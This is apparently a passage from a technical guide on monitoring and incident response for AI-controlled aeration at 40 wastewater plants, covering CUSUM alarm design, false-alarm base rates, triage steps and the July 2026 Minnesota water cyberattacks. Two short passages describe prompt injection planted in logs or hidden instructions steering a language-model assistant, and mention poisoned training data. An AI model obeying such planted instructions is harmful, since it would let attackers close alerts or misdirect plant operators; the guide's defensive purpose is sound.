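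Each week, the reviewer could pick ten remote sessions at random, trace each to its work order and ask the operator whether the work took place. Once a month, a manager could add an account with no permissions, without telling the reviewer, to check whether the reviewer notices it. An unexplained program change or unmatched command should alert someone immediately, even at night, because weekly review would have been too slow to catch the intruder in Monterrey.

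Vendors could save the reviewer a lot of time by having a language model read the logs. But outsiders can plant instructions in a log, for example by typing one as the username when trying to sign in, so the model should not be able to close alerts or delete records.

### What the operator has to watch

The vendor can see all 40 plants, but at each one it sees little beyond the data that passes through its own gateway.

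| Area | What the vendor can see | What the operator has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The aeration AI | Inputs, decisions and setpoints | Whether the water matches the readings |
| Controllers | Replies to the AI, and the program if the operator grants read access | Key switches, and program changes by the integrator |
| Remote access | Sessions by its own staff | Sessions by every supplier, including the AI vendor |
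| The site | Almost nothing | Visitors, cabinets, keys and missing equipment |
| Other customers | The same change appearing elsewhere | Warnings from the vendor and neighbouring utilities |

Boden sent his commands from a car near the utility's radio repeaters. An AI vendor's cloud service would not have recorded the car, though a maintenance worker might have noticed it. The vendor also won't know that a basin smells as if it is short of air, or that a technician has just left the integrator, unless someone tells it.

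The operator has to monitor the AI vendor too. CISA warns that when vendors disclose too little, operators may not know that a product makes outside connections or changes standard engineering work. The operator should therefore log traffic from the vendor's gateway at its own firewall and compare it with the destinations the vendor declared. CISA recommends tracking outgoing data by device and by identity, which would show, for example, if the assistant started sending ten times as much text as usual.

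A small municipality may have no one who can read a firewall log. It can hire someone who can, preferably someone independent of the vendor whose traffic needs checking. Its own staff can still do the physical checks in a five-minute round of the cabinets at each shift change.

The vendor and the operator should agree in writing on who watches each signal in the table outside working hours. Signals tend to go unwatched when each party assumes the other is watching them. The integrator's modem is a typical case, because the AI vendor doesn't use it and the operator may not know it exists. The agreement should also let the vendor warn its other customers about a suspicious change without naming the plant where it appeared.

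### Keeping the monitoring link from becoming a way in

Monitoring software often needs access to many devices to collect data. If it can also change those devices, an intruder who takes it over gains control of most of the plant. Even read-only access would help an attacker, as PLCBench showed.

The monitoring system should therefore have read-only access and its own credentials, separate from those used to send setpoints. Unlike the aeration AI, it doesn't need to send anything back into the plant, so its records can go out through a one-way data diode. If the reviewer finds a problem, they can phone the control room.

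With one-way monitoring, the vendor can't log in through the diode to repair or update a recorder, so somebody has to visit the site. For 40 plants, one update might mean 40 trips, and project managers will be tempted to add a remote-support connection "just for the rollout". If the operator agrees to one, it should go through the operator's own gateway, stay off by default and close automatically after each session.

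Frequent queries from monitoring software can disrupt some old controllers. Monitoring a copy of the network traffic is safer, and the vendor should try any active scan on a spare controller first. Before records leave the plant, software should remove passwords and any network details the reviewer doesn't need, because a stolen central log of 40 plants could otherwise help an attacker target all of them.

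When the installation team leaves, the operator and vendor should together review the original list of accounts, programs, modems and borrowed equipment, and remove or collect everything that was only for the rollout. The operator should withhold the final payment until this is done.

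## Telling an attack from a fault: thresholds and false alarms

An alarm based on the gap between two oxygen probes' readings needs a threshold for how wide that gap can get. If the threshold is too low, staff at the 40 plants will get false alarms all day and learn to ignore them. If it is too high, a basin could run short of air for days before anyone checks. Operators can use statistics to estimate how many false alarms each threshold would cause and how long it would delay detection. But no threshold can distinguish an attack from a dirty probe, so staff also need a fixed order of checks to follow after an alarm.

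### Residuals

A residual is a measured value minus the value expected at that moment. The expected value can come from a second instrument, a physical calculation or a model. The setpoint is a poor expected value for the probe that controls the blowers, because the control loop keeps the residual near zero even when the probe is wrong.

Suppose plant 12 has a second probe in the same water and uses its reading as the expected value. The difference between the two probes varies from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.2 mg/L. If $x(t)$ is the controlling probe's reading and $\hat{x}(t)$ the second probe's, the residual in standard deviations is

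$$z(t) = \frac{x(t) - \hat{x}(t)}{0.2}$$

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit at three standard deviations, here 0.6 mg/L. If the noise is normally distributed, about one in 370 readings crosses this limit by chance. A fixed limit applies to each reading separately, so it is slow to catch a steady error of 0.3 mg/L.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction:

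$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k\bigr)$$

The alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every reading, so ordinary noise tends to pull the sum back towards zero. The sum can't go below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would delay the detection of a later error. A mirror-image sum catches downward shifts:

$$S^-(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S^-(t-1) - z(t) - k\bigr)$$

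Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to catch. A $k$ of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, or 0.2 mg/L. With $h = 5$, a morning at plant 12 might look like this:

| Time | Residual (mg/L) | $z$ | $S$ | $S^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:40 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6:45 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6:50 | +0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
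| 6:55 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7:00 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 7:05 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 7:10 | +0.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) | 0 |

No residual reached the fixed limit of 0.6, but the sum crossed its threshold at 7:10. It was last at zero at 6:45, so the error probably began around 6:50, and staff can look for logins and commands from that time. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives a formula for the size of the shift. With $N$ readings since the sum was last at zero, the estimate is

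$$0.2\left(k + \frac{S}{N}\right) = 0.2\left(0.5 + \frac{5.5}{5}\right) = 0.32 \text{ mg/L}$$

### How often the alarm sounds

Engineers judge such tests by the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when there is no shift, since every alarm is then false, and short after a shift. The columns for the fixed limit and $h = 5$ come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length)* by the statistics software maker JMP, and the last column is a calculation.

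| Shift (mg/L) | Fixed limit of 0.6 | CUSUM, $h = 5$ | CUSUM, $h = 9.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | about 28,700 |
| 0.05 | 281 | 139 | about 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 10.4 | about 19 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 5.75 | about 10 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | about 4 |

The calculation uses Siegmund's approximation, which Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, sets out for a test in one direction:

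$$\text{ARL} = \frac{2\Delta b - 1 + e^{-2\Delta b}}{2\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift, measured in standard deviations, minus $k$, and $b = h + 1.166$. With no shift and $h = 5$, the formula gives 938 readings. Running an upward and a downward test together halves this to 469, within 1% of the published 465. For shifts of 0.05 and 0.3 mg/L, the formula gives 140 and 5.7 readings, which also agree well with the published values.

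At one reading every five minutes, each plant would produce one false alarm per 465 readings, or about every 39 hours. That rate may be tolerable at a single plant, but the fleet takes 11,520 readings a day and would produce about 25 false alarms daily.

The test catches a shift of 0.3 mg/L in about half an hour, because each reading adds an average of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. A shift of 0.05 mg/L adds an average of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so only a run of chance noise can carry the sum past the threshold, which takes nearly 12 hours on average. This delay matters little, because biofilm alone can cause an error 20 times as large as the 0.05 mg/L shift.

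Raising $h$ to 9.1 reduces false alarms to about one per plant every 100 days, or 0.4 a day across the fleet, but the test then takes about 49 minutes to detect a shift of 0.3 mg/L. That delay is acceptable for an aeration basin, where harm takes hours, but not for a pump that can overheat in minutes.

After staff clean or replace a probe, they can start both sums at $h/2$ instead of zero in case the repair failed. According to the same textbook chapter, with $h = 5$ this cuts the time to catch a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

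### Why plant data break the assumptions

The run lengths in the table are based on three assumptions: the readings are independent, the noise is normal, and engineers know its mean and standard deviation. All three are likely to be false at a treatment plant.

Correlation between readings distorts this estimate the most. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) attributes the correlation to how quickly a process absorbs a disturbance relative to how often sensors sample it. If a basin takes an hour to recover from a surge of sewage, the surge affects 12 successive readings taken five minutes apart. A residual that is high by chance is then likely to be followed by more high ones, and the sum climbs as if the probe had failed. The fleet could therefore produce far more than 25 false alarms a day.

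Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. Another remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and test only the residual, the part that the prediction missed. This removes much of the correlation, but it can also hide the error, because once the probe has shifted, the model predicts the next reading from a shifted one. *Combined Quality Control Scheme for Monitoring Autocorrelated Process* (Tyagi and Yadav, 2024) shows that the residual then shrinks to $1 - \phi$ times the shift, where $\phi$ is the correlation between successive readings. At a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the error remains visible.

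*Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (Chin and Apley, 2008) reports simulations with thresholds set to give a false alarm every 500 readings. An error that took 5.45 readings to detect in uncorrelated data took about 130 at a correlation of 0.9. With a reading every five minutes, the delay grows from 27 minutes to nearly 11 hours. The expected value should therefore come from another instrument or a physical calculation rather than from the suspect probe's own history.

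Correlation also makes the baseline less reliable. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting up a chart. At plant 12, 125 readings cover just over ten hours, which may not include a storm or even a morning peak. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9, those 125 readings estimate the mean only about as well as seven independent ones would.

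If the noise isn't normally distributed, the interval between false alarms can be much longer or shorter than designed, as *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found in simulations. Instead of relying on the tables, the vendor can replay several months of ordinary plant records, count the alarms, and raise $h$ until staff can investigate every one. This only works if the records contain no attack.

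### Why most alarms are false

Even a well-tuned detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that an attack occurs once in 10,000 plant-days, which for 40 plants means once every 250 days. A detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal plant-days. If $p$ is the probability of an attack on a given plant-day, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

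$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

In those 250 days, staff would investigate about 100 false alarms for each attack. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. It also warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The same arithmetic explains why detectors look better in research papers. In the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues used, 12.14% of records came from attacks. With attacks that common, 93% of alarms from a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be real attacks.

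Now suppose an independent second check also catches about 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of normal days. If staff respond only when both give an alarm, detection falls to about 90% and false alarms fall to 0.01%:

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.90}{0.0001 \times 0.90 + 0.9999 \times 0.0001} \approx 47\%$$

Nearly half of the alarms are then real. The price is that the plant misses about 10% of attacks instead of 5%.

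### Why independence is hard to achieve

The 0.01% comes from multiplying 1% by 1%, which is valid only if the two checks raise false alarms independently. Two successive readings from one probe are not independent. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) puts the chance of two successive false alarms at 0.0027², or about 7 in a million, assuming independence. If the readings had a correlation of 0.9, the second would cross the same limit about 45% of the time after the first did, and the chance of two successive false alarms would be more than 100 times that figure.

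One event can also affect several separate instruments. A storm changes the airflow, the ammonia and the load together, and may trigger every check based on them. If 10% of the first check's false alarms come from events that also trigger the second, the combined false alarm rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 47% to about 8%.

Some checks depend on each other by design. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines charts that use a helper measurement to improve the estimate of the main one. When only the helper measurement shifted, the charts gave many false alarms about the main one, especially if the two were strongly correlated. At plant 12, fouling on the second probe would set off an alarm about the first.

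An intruder in the PLC can also falsify the readings from both probes at once, so the best second check uses a different kind of evidence that reaches staff by a different route. A hand-held measurement works well alongside the CUSUM test. So does the log that matches setpoint commands to decisions, because storms and biofilm don't create unexplained commands.

### Fixed limits, physical balances and learned detectors

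The main types of detector fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them.

| Type | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Common cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Large, sudden errors | Harmful values inside the limit | Storms and unusual loads |
| Physical-balance check | Readings that contradict each other | Falsified readings that still agree | Leaks, fouled flow meters, a poor estimate of the balance |
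| Learned detector | Unusual combinations of many readings | Attacks that resemble its training data | New equipment, new seasons, changed operation |

A fixed limit is easy to explain and can run in the PLC. It also detects shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations slightly faster than a CUSUM test with $h = 5$, so engineers often run both.

A physical-balance check calculates what a reading should be from conservation of mass. Suppose that a lift station's tank has a floor area of 10 m², receives 30 litres a second and pumps out 50. In five minutes its level should change by

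$$\frac{(0.030 - 0.050) \times 300}{10} = -0.6 \text{ m}$$

If the flow readings mean a tank's level should have changed but the level reading hasn't moved, at least one of the readings is wrong. This kind of check works well for tanks and pumps. It is much less precise for oxygen in an aeration basin, because the bacteria's demand and the share of oxygen that dissolves both keep changing.

Learned detectors can find relationships that no engineer has written down, but there is little evidence from working plants. Joshi and colleagues compare 16 earlier studies, 13 of which used data from SWaT or its companion testbed for water distribution, WADI. Their own detector is small enough to run on PLC-class hardware, so it could keep working when the cloud link is down, though an intruder who controls that hardware could switch it off. Ozbek and colleagues note that no family of detectors is best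 everywhere and that rankings change with the scoring method.

Real industrial data are mainly useful for measuring false alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach* found that, on temperature records from a working factory, classical fixed-limit charts would have caused far more stoppages than the factory's own rules. *Use of CUSUM methods for water-quality monitoring in storages* reached a more favourable conclusion about cumulative sums, but only for reasonably buffered systems such as large reservoirs, unlike an aeration basin, which has a new pollution peak every morning. Nobody can measure how often any detector catches real attacks on a sewage plant's AI, because no such attack is publicly known.

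The 40 plants could sensibly start with fixed limits for sudden dangers, balance checks at tanks and lift stations, and a CUSUM test on the two oxygen probes. A learned detector could run alongside them for a year, sending its alarms only to the vendor's reviewer until its error rate is known.

### An order for checking an alarm

If an alarm comes with rising ammonia or a tank close to overflowing, staff should protect the process before they investigate the cause. Otherwise, the following order of checks suits the running example. It starts with evidence of an attack because those records take only minutes to check, and ends with drift because it develops slowly and takes longest to confirm.

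| Step | Check | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack records | Look for unmatched commands, program changes and unexplained logins since the error began | Any of these means treating the alarm as hostile at once |
| 2. Operator action | Ask the people on site, by phone, what they changed, and compare their answer with the work orders | A confirmed cleaning, calibration or manual setpoint explains a shift at that exact time |
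| 3. The water itself | Take a hand-held reading | It shows which probe is wrong, or that both are right and the problem lies elsewhere |
| 4. The reading's path | Compare the probe's own display, the PLC's value and the model's logged input | An error already present at the probe suggests a sensor fault; a value that changes on the way suggests a wrong scaling setting or falsification |
| 5. The sensor | Photograph and record everything, then clean and recalibrate the probe | An error that disappears was probably fouling |
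| 6. The model | Run the logged inputs through a known-good copy of the model | Different setpoints suggest altered software; the same poor setpoints suggest drift or poisoned training data |

In the plant 12 example, suppose nobody touched the probe and step 1 found nothing. The hand-held meter and the controlling probe's own display both read 1.7 mg/L, but the PLC shows 2.0. The probe is therefore accurate, and cleaning it would waste an hour. Biofilm also wouldn't add 0.3 mg/L in five minutes. Someone may have entered a wrong scaling value, but unless that person comes forward, staff should assume an intruder changed the scaling.

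Step 6 can't fully separate drift from poisoned data, because a known-good copy of a poisoned model gives the same bad setpoints. Drift usually worsens gradually as the season or the plant changes. If the model is wrong only during morning peaks, the vendor should check the training records for those hours against the separately stored originals.

### When to treat an ambiguous alarm as hostile

Staff don't need to believe that an attack is likely before they act. If $q$ is the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss a response would prevent and $c$ the cost of the response, acting is worthwhile when

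$$qL > c$$

In the earlier example of a plant that saves €10,800 a year, running it on its conventional schedule for a day loses about €30 in savings. For illustration, we assume that a technician's visit costs €200 and a successful attack would cost €100,000. Responding to an alarm with both measures is then worthwhile if $q$, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 0.23%. Even an alarm from the single detector meets this threshold, although only 0.9% of its alarms are real. Disconnecting all 40 plants costs far more and needs stronger evidence.

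The probability also changes with events. During a campaign like the one in July 2026, plants with the same controllers might be attacked once in 100 plant-days. About 49% of the single detector's alarms would then be real. A warning about the plant's equipment or its integrator is therefore a reason to treat an alarm as hostile immediately. A disabled alarm, a lost login to a controller, or the same unexplained change at another plant is also a reason to do so.

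For everything else, staff need a deadline for confirming an innocent cause, and it should be shorter than the time in which the suspected fault could do harm. An hour is reasonable for a basin that can let ammonia through within a few hours, but staff may have only minutes at a lift station close to overflowing. If nobody has confirmed an innocent cause by the deadline, staff should treat the alarm as an attack. A plausible cause isn't enough, since biofilm is always plausible at a sewage plant. To confirm biofilm, staff should see it on the probe and see the error disappear after cleaning.

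Whoever closes an alarm should record its confirmed cause and how long the checks took. After a year, the vendor can use these records to replace the invented 1% with the fleet's measured false-alarm rate and adjust the thresholds for each plant.

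## The first hours after a suspected compromise

When staff start treating an alarm as an attack, they usually don't know how the intruder got in or what else the intruder can reach. They have to act anyway, because sewage keeps arriving while they investigate. In the first hours they keep the process safe and limit what the intruder can do, leaving rebuilding for later.

### Six steps and who decides them

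The table gives an order of action for the running example. The steps can overlap if two people are on site.

| Step | Who decides | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect people and the process | The operator on shift | The safe state of each machine, and where its local switch is |
| 2. Confirm readings by independent means | The operator on shift | Which readings matter most, and where the hand-held meters are |
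| 3. Take control away from the AI | The operator on shift, or the vendor if it sees the problem first | A tested fallback, and no penalty for using it |
| 4. Cut the attacker's access | The manager on call | A printed list of connections and what each cut disables |
| 5. Preserve evidence | The operator's security lead or a contractor | Who keeps the written log, and which records expire soonest |
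| 6. Warn other sites | The manager on call, and the vendor's incident lead | Phone numbers, and permission to warn others without naming the plant |

The operator on shift should not need permission for the first three steps. They are easy to reverse, and a tank may overflow while the operator tries to wake a manager. Cutting connections can leave the control room unable to see remote sites, so the manager should make that decision. If nobody answers the phone within ten minutes, the operator should decide.

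Before anyone starts a pump by hand, someone has to check that no technician is working on it. Staff should then look at the tank and measure the oxygen themselves, since the attackers in the April advisory falsified operator displays. Staff should turn off the AI before cutting the attacker's access because using the selector switch takes seconds, while finding every connection can take hours.

Preserving evidence is the fifth step, but staff can easily destroy evidence during the first four. Someone should write down the time of each action from the start and photograph each screen before changing anything. Neither task should delay starting a pump.

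### Why switching machines off can cause a spill

Shutting down equipment after a suspected compromise can cause a spill at a lift station, whereas an office worker who shuts down an infected laptop may lose an afternoon's work. Suppose an intruder has changed the password on the station's PLC but left its program alone, so the pump still starts and stops with the tank level. If a technician then cuts power to the cabinet, the pump will stop and the tank will fill until it overflows, even though the intruder had only locked staff out.

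Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, which can show what programs were running and who was connected. WaterISAC's *Hacked?* (2019) passes on advice from the security firm F-Secure to unplug the networks, leave the power on and write down what happened with pen and paper. EPA's *Incident Action Checklist* (2024) likewise advises utilities to disconnect compromised computers if possible, but not to turn them off or reboot them. If equipment is endangering someone, however, staff should stop it at once, even if evidence is lost.

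Whether to shut down the process itself depends on what it does. A waste-sorting line or a cleaning robot can stop for a day without much harm. A drinking-water plant can stop for as long as its tower holds enough water. A sewage works can't stop the inflow, so staff have to run the plant by hand or leave it to local automatic controls.

### Braham: one plant and a water tower

Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two people in its public works department. On 27 July 2026, during the campaign against US water systems, an operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running. The mayor told MPR News that there was power but "no controls."

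At about 9:30 a.m., the city announced that its water plant was offline "for an unknown reason", according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). A few hours later, the city blamed a cyberattack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that staff recognised the attack after learning that at least four other communities had been hit.

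The mayor said that public works isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran*, reports that restoring the flow took a couple of hours after workers took manual control of the pump. Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, writes that officials shut down the whole computer system to cut off outside access and the water was back by Monday night. The reported times may differ because they were measured from different moments.

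Residents used water from the water tower in the meantime, and the city asked them to use less for a few hours. The city administrator told Carlson that the attackers could not have changed the chemical doses remotely, because someone has to be inside the plant to do that.

Water was flowing again the same day, but the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that a week later the plant was still disconnected from the internet, and the city's small staff had to be there in person to change anything. A utility that plans only for the first 90 minutes may not have enough staff to keep operating this way for days.

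### Plymouth: 16 sites to visit

In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, 14 lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings at about 12:30 a.m. that Monday, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026).

Nitzsche (2026) writes in *From Warning To Reality* that the city's IT staff disconnected the cellular equipment at the towers and lift stations. Public works director Michael Thompson described the result as "a full manual operation". Crews drove to the stations and towers to check that they were working, and the city put extra staff on duty. Thompson said that if the pumps had stopped and nobody had noticed quickly, sewage could have backed up into basements. It's unclear whether any pumps stopped or whether staff just couldn't monitor them remotely.

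The City of Plymouth restored the links on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the attack, and watched the system overnight, according to its *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). The city reported no effect on water levels or quality. Crews were still making manual checks a week later.

Braham had one plant to restart and could use stored water in the meantime. Plymouth had 16 sites to visit, and a lift station can hold incoming sewage only until its empty space fills up.

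Nearby Maple Plain had two incidents in July 2026. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes a loss of water pressure on 11 July to a failed radio link and disabled communication alarms. On 27 July, the city was among the victims of the cyberattack and declared a local emergency, which lasted until 29 July. A dead link and a missing alarm could have been signs of an attack on either date. Steps 1 and 2 would have been right both times, so staff can start them before they know the cause.

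### How the two responses compare with official advice

Three days after the attacks began, the FBI and EPA recommended practising manual operation and routinely testing backups, standby systems and the ability to run the plant without outside networks. Both cities managed the essential parts of this by disconnecting and continuing to operate by hand.

The agencies also advise checking that a backup contains no malicious logic before loading it. A restart within 90 minutes leaves little time to do that, or to copy the affected system as evidence, as EPA recommends. The mayor's account mentions neither step, though staff may have done both. A fast restart was defensible because the tower was draining. Running the pump by hand while someone checked the backup would have been safer, if Braham had enough staff.

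CISA's *Incident Response Guide* (2024), written with the FBI and EPA for the water sector, would have helped less in the first hour. It mainly covers whom to contact and what federal agencies can offer, and it leaves containment to the utility's own plan. It also advises utilities to rule out ordinary errors, such as a badly configured firewall, before reporting an incident. That check makes sense before reporting, but staff shouldn't wait to finish it before protecting the process.

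An FBI specialist team can reach a site in the continental United States within 24 hours of activation. That is fast for an investigation but too slow to help with a tank that fills in 90 minutes. The utility can save the team time by deciding beforehand who may sign the consent form and by keeping a current network diagram on paper.

Commercial help may be slow too. Nitzsche, who works for the equipment maker ABB, writes that victims struggled to find experts in containment and forensics, and that plants with clean backups recovered within hours while others ran by hand for longer. He gives no numbers, and ABB sells products for this work. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on isolating vital systems, also warns that operators will compete for vendors, integrators and incident responders in a crisis. A plant's plan for the first hours should therefore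 work without outside help.

### Twelve pumping stations and three crews

Suppose one of the 40 municipalities has 12 pumping stations, and an intruder stops the pumps at all of them at once. Each station has 60 m³ of spare storage and takes in 40 m³ of sewage an hour. If $V$ is the spare storage and $q$ the inflow, the time until a station overflows is

$$t = \frac{V}{q} = \frac{60}{40} = 1.5 \text{ hours}$$

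The municipality has three crews, and each needs 30 minutes per station, including the drive, to get the pump running by hand. The crews have restored three stations after 30 minutes, six after 60 and nine after 90, just in time. They restore the last three after two hours, which is too late. Each of those stations overflows for half an hour and spills 20 m³, for a total of 60 m³.

This assumes the crews leave the moment the pumps stop. If they leave 15 minutes late, the third group also overflows and the total spill doubles to 120 m³. In this range, every minute of delay adds 4 m³, so spending 15 minutes arguing about whether the alarm is real would add as much sewage to the spill as having too few crews.

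The table compares some remedies. Local automatic control here means a float switch wired directly to the pump.

| Arrangement | Crews finish after | Spill if crews leave at once | Spill if they leave 15 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three crews | 120 minutes | 60 m³ | 120 m³ |
| Four crews | 90 minutes | None | 40 m³ |
| Three crews, with local control at three stations | 90 minutes | None | 30 m³ |
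| Three crews, with local control at six stations | 60 minutes | None | None |

A fourth crew prevents the spill only if nothing goes wrong. Adding a fifth would not save time, because five crews still need three rounds to cover 12 stations. Six crews would finish in an hour, but few municipalities can find six crews at 3 a.m. Float switches at six stations have the same effect without the need to call in more crews.

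Visiting the stations with the least storage first makes no difference here because all 12 are identical, but real stations differ. Suppose three have 40 m³ of spare storage, six have 60 and three have 80, for the same total. If three crews start with the smallest, they get each station running just before it would overflow. If they start with the largest, the three smallest overflow for an hour each and spill a total of 120 m³. A printed list of stations, ordered from least to most storage, would prevent this spill at almost no cost.

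The list should rank stations by time to overflow, not by storage alone. A station with 80 m³ of free space and an inflow of 80 m³ an hour fills in one hour, while a station with 40 m³ of space and an inflow of 20 m³ an hour takes two hours. Where times are equal, crews should first visit the stations where a spill would do the most harm, such as one next to a row of basements rather than a field.

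If rain doubles the inflow at the original 12 stations to 80 m³ an hour, they overflow after 45 minutes. Three crews could keep only the first three stations from overflowing, and the other nine would spill 540 m³ before the crews finished. The municipality therefore needs a separate plan for storms, with tanker trucks or more float switches.

When a crew starts a pump by hand, someone also has to stop it before the tank runs dry and the pump overheats. If the crew empties the tank, turns off the pump and leaves, the tank is full again 90 minutes later. Three crews can make only nine visits in that time, so they can't keep up with 12 stations. Manual operation can therefore gain a few hours, and the crews should use their first visits to get local automatic control working wherever they can.

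### Disconnect the intruder or keep watching

Investigators on office networks sometimes leave an intruder connected until they have found every account and machine the intruder uses, so they can cut off all access at once. This can make sense because the route staff have found may not be the only one. CISA describes a Californian water utility where ransomware had been in the system for about a month before anyone discovered it in August 2021.

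Plant staff should leave an intruder connected and watch only if the intruder can't command any equipment. Otherwise, they should cut the connection, even if this alerts the intruder and means they lose information. They can often still collect some of this information by blocking commands while a recorder continues to copy the network traffic.

Unplugging a lift station's modem may stop an attacker, but it also stops the level readings and alarms, so somebody has to drive there. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore suggests isolating a system in stages. In its example, a fictional electricity company first ends remote workers' access to the OT, then remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between OT and non-OT networks, then the less important links to other OT networks. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely.

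The company sets a trigger for each stage in advance so that the manager on call doesn't have to invent a policy during an incident. For the 40 plants, an unexplained vendor login could trigger the first stage, and an altered PLC program could justify going straight to the last.

The agency recommends keeping the plan on paper and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some can miss dependencies between them. For example, the control room may depend on the office network for logins or clock synchronization. After disconnecting, staff should keep checking that the systems remain isolated, since a forgotten modem could still connect them to an outside network. The agency accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for utilities with widely scattered sites, and for them it places more emphasis on protecting the links that must remain.

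### Stop the AI or only its power to act

The urgent task is to stop the AI's commands from reaching the blowers. The selector switch does this by returning the PLC to its stored schedule. The model can keep running in shadow mode so that investigators can compare its recommendations with those of a known-good copy given the same readings. This comparison helps show whether someone has altered the model.

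If the gateway computer that runs or relays the model may be compromised, staff should unplug its network cables and leave it powered on. Turning the switch is not enough, because the intruder could still use the gateway to reach other equipment.

The vendor should immediately remove all of the language-model assistant's tools but save the current conversation, the documents the assistant had read and any commands waiting for approval. Closing the session may erase the hidden instruction that caused the trouble. Staff shouldn't ask the assistant to explain what happened, because its answer may still follow the attacker's instructions.

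### One plant or all 40

An operator can take its own plant off AI control at any time. The vendor has to decide what to do about the other 39 plants, based on whether the problem could involve something the plants share.

Suspending one plant is enough if the evidence points to that plant's gateway credential or a modem at its site, and each plant has its own credential. The vendor should suspend all 40 plants if the evidence involves the central service, an engineer's account with access to many plants, the key that signs updates, or a recent release. It should also suspend them all if a second plant shows the same unexplained change, or if nobody can say within an hour whether the problem is confined to one plant.

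Pausing the AI's setpoints everywhere is cheaper than it sounds. At €30 in lost savings per plant, a day's pause costs €1,200. If an attack through the shared service would cost €100,000 at each plant, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack is above

$$\frac{1{,}200}{40 \times 100{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

Cutting every outside connection at all 40 plants is much more expensive, because crews would have to visit all the remote pumping stations. The vendor should keep the two measures separate and be ready to use the less expensive one on weak evidence.

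The main risk in a fleet-wide pause is a fallback that doesn't work. If each plant's fallback has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among the 40 plants is about 33%. A PLC whose fallback fails might hold a low setpoint through the morning peak. Each operator therefore has to confirm that its PLC has switched to the stored schedule, and the vendor has to call any operator who doesn't reply.

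The vendor should have one named person on call with the authority to pause the fleet without asking sales or management. Resuming should require each operator's consent.

### What the vendor does in the first hour

The vendor first saves a list of active sessions, because cancelling them may delete the record of who was connected. This step should be automatic and take seconds. The vendor then revokes the credentials that can send commands, along with any login tokens already issued, since a token may keep working after a password change. If monitoring has its own read-only credentials and nothing suggests that the intruder has them, the vendor can leave them active and continue to watch the plants.

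Next, the vendor freezes all releases of software, models and configurations, in case the intruder has reached the update system. It also has to stop automatic retraining, or the model may learn from falsified readings. It should suspend automatic deletion of old logs. If a security fix has to go out during the freeze, a second person should approve it.

CISA advises operators to define incident response and audit duties in their cloud contracts. Otherwise, the vendor may spend the first hour consulting its lawyers about what it can tell customers.

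A utility that suspects a compromise should report it early, even if it isn't certain. Braham recognised its attack partly because it had heard about other towns. Plymouth's crews had noticed trouble nine hours before Braham announced its outage. However, nobody has published when Braham's controls failed, so an earlier warning might not have helped. According to McLaughlin, WaterISAC called its members, about 400 in all, together to pass on what the federal government knew.

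The two cities' public notices are good models. Braham first said that it didn't know the cause, and Plymouth said that it suspected a cyberattack. Both updated their statements later. A vendor's first message to the 40 operators could read:

> At 7:40 we found a setpoint at one plant that our model did not send. We don't know the cause. We have stopped sending setpoints to all plants. Your PLC should be on its stored schedule by 7:55. Please confirm this at the panel, check the oxygen with a hand-held meter and call us if anything looks wrong. We will call again by 9:00.

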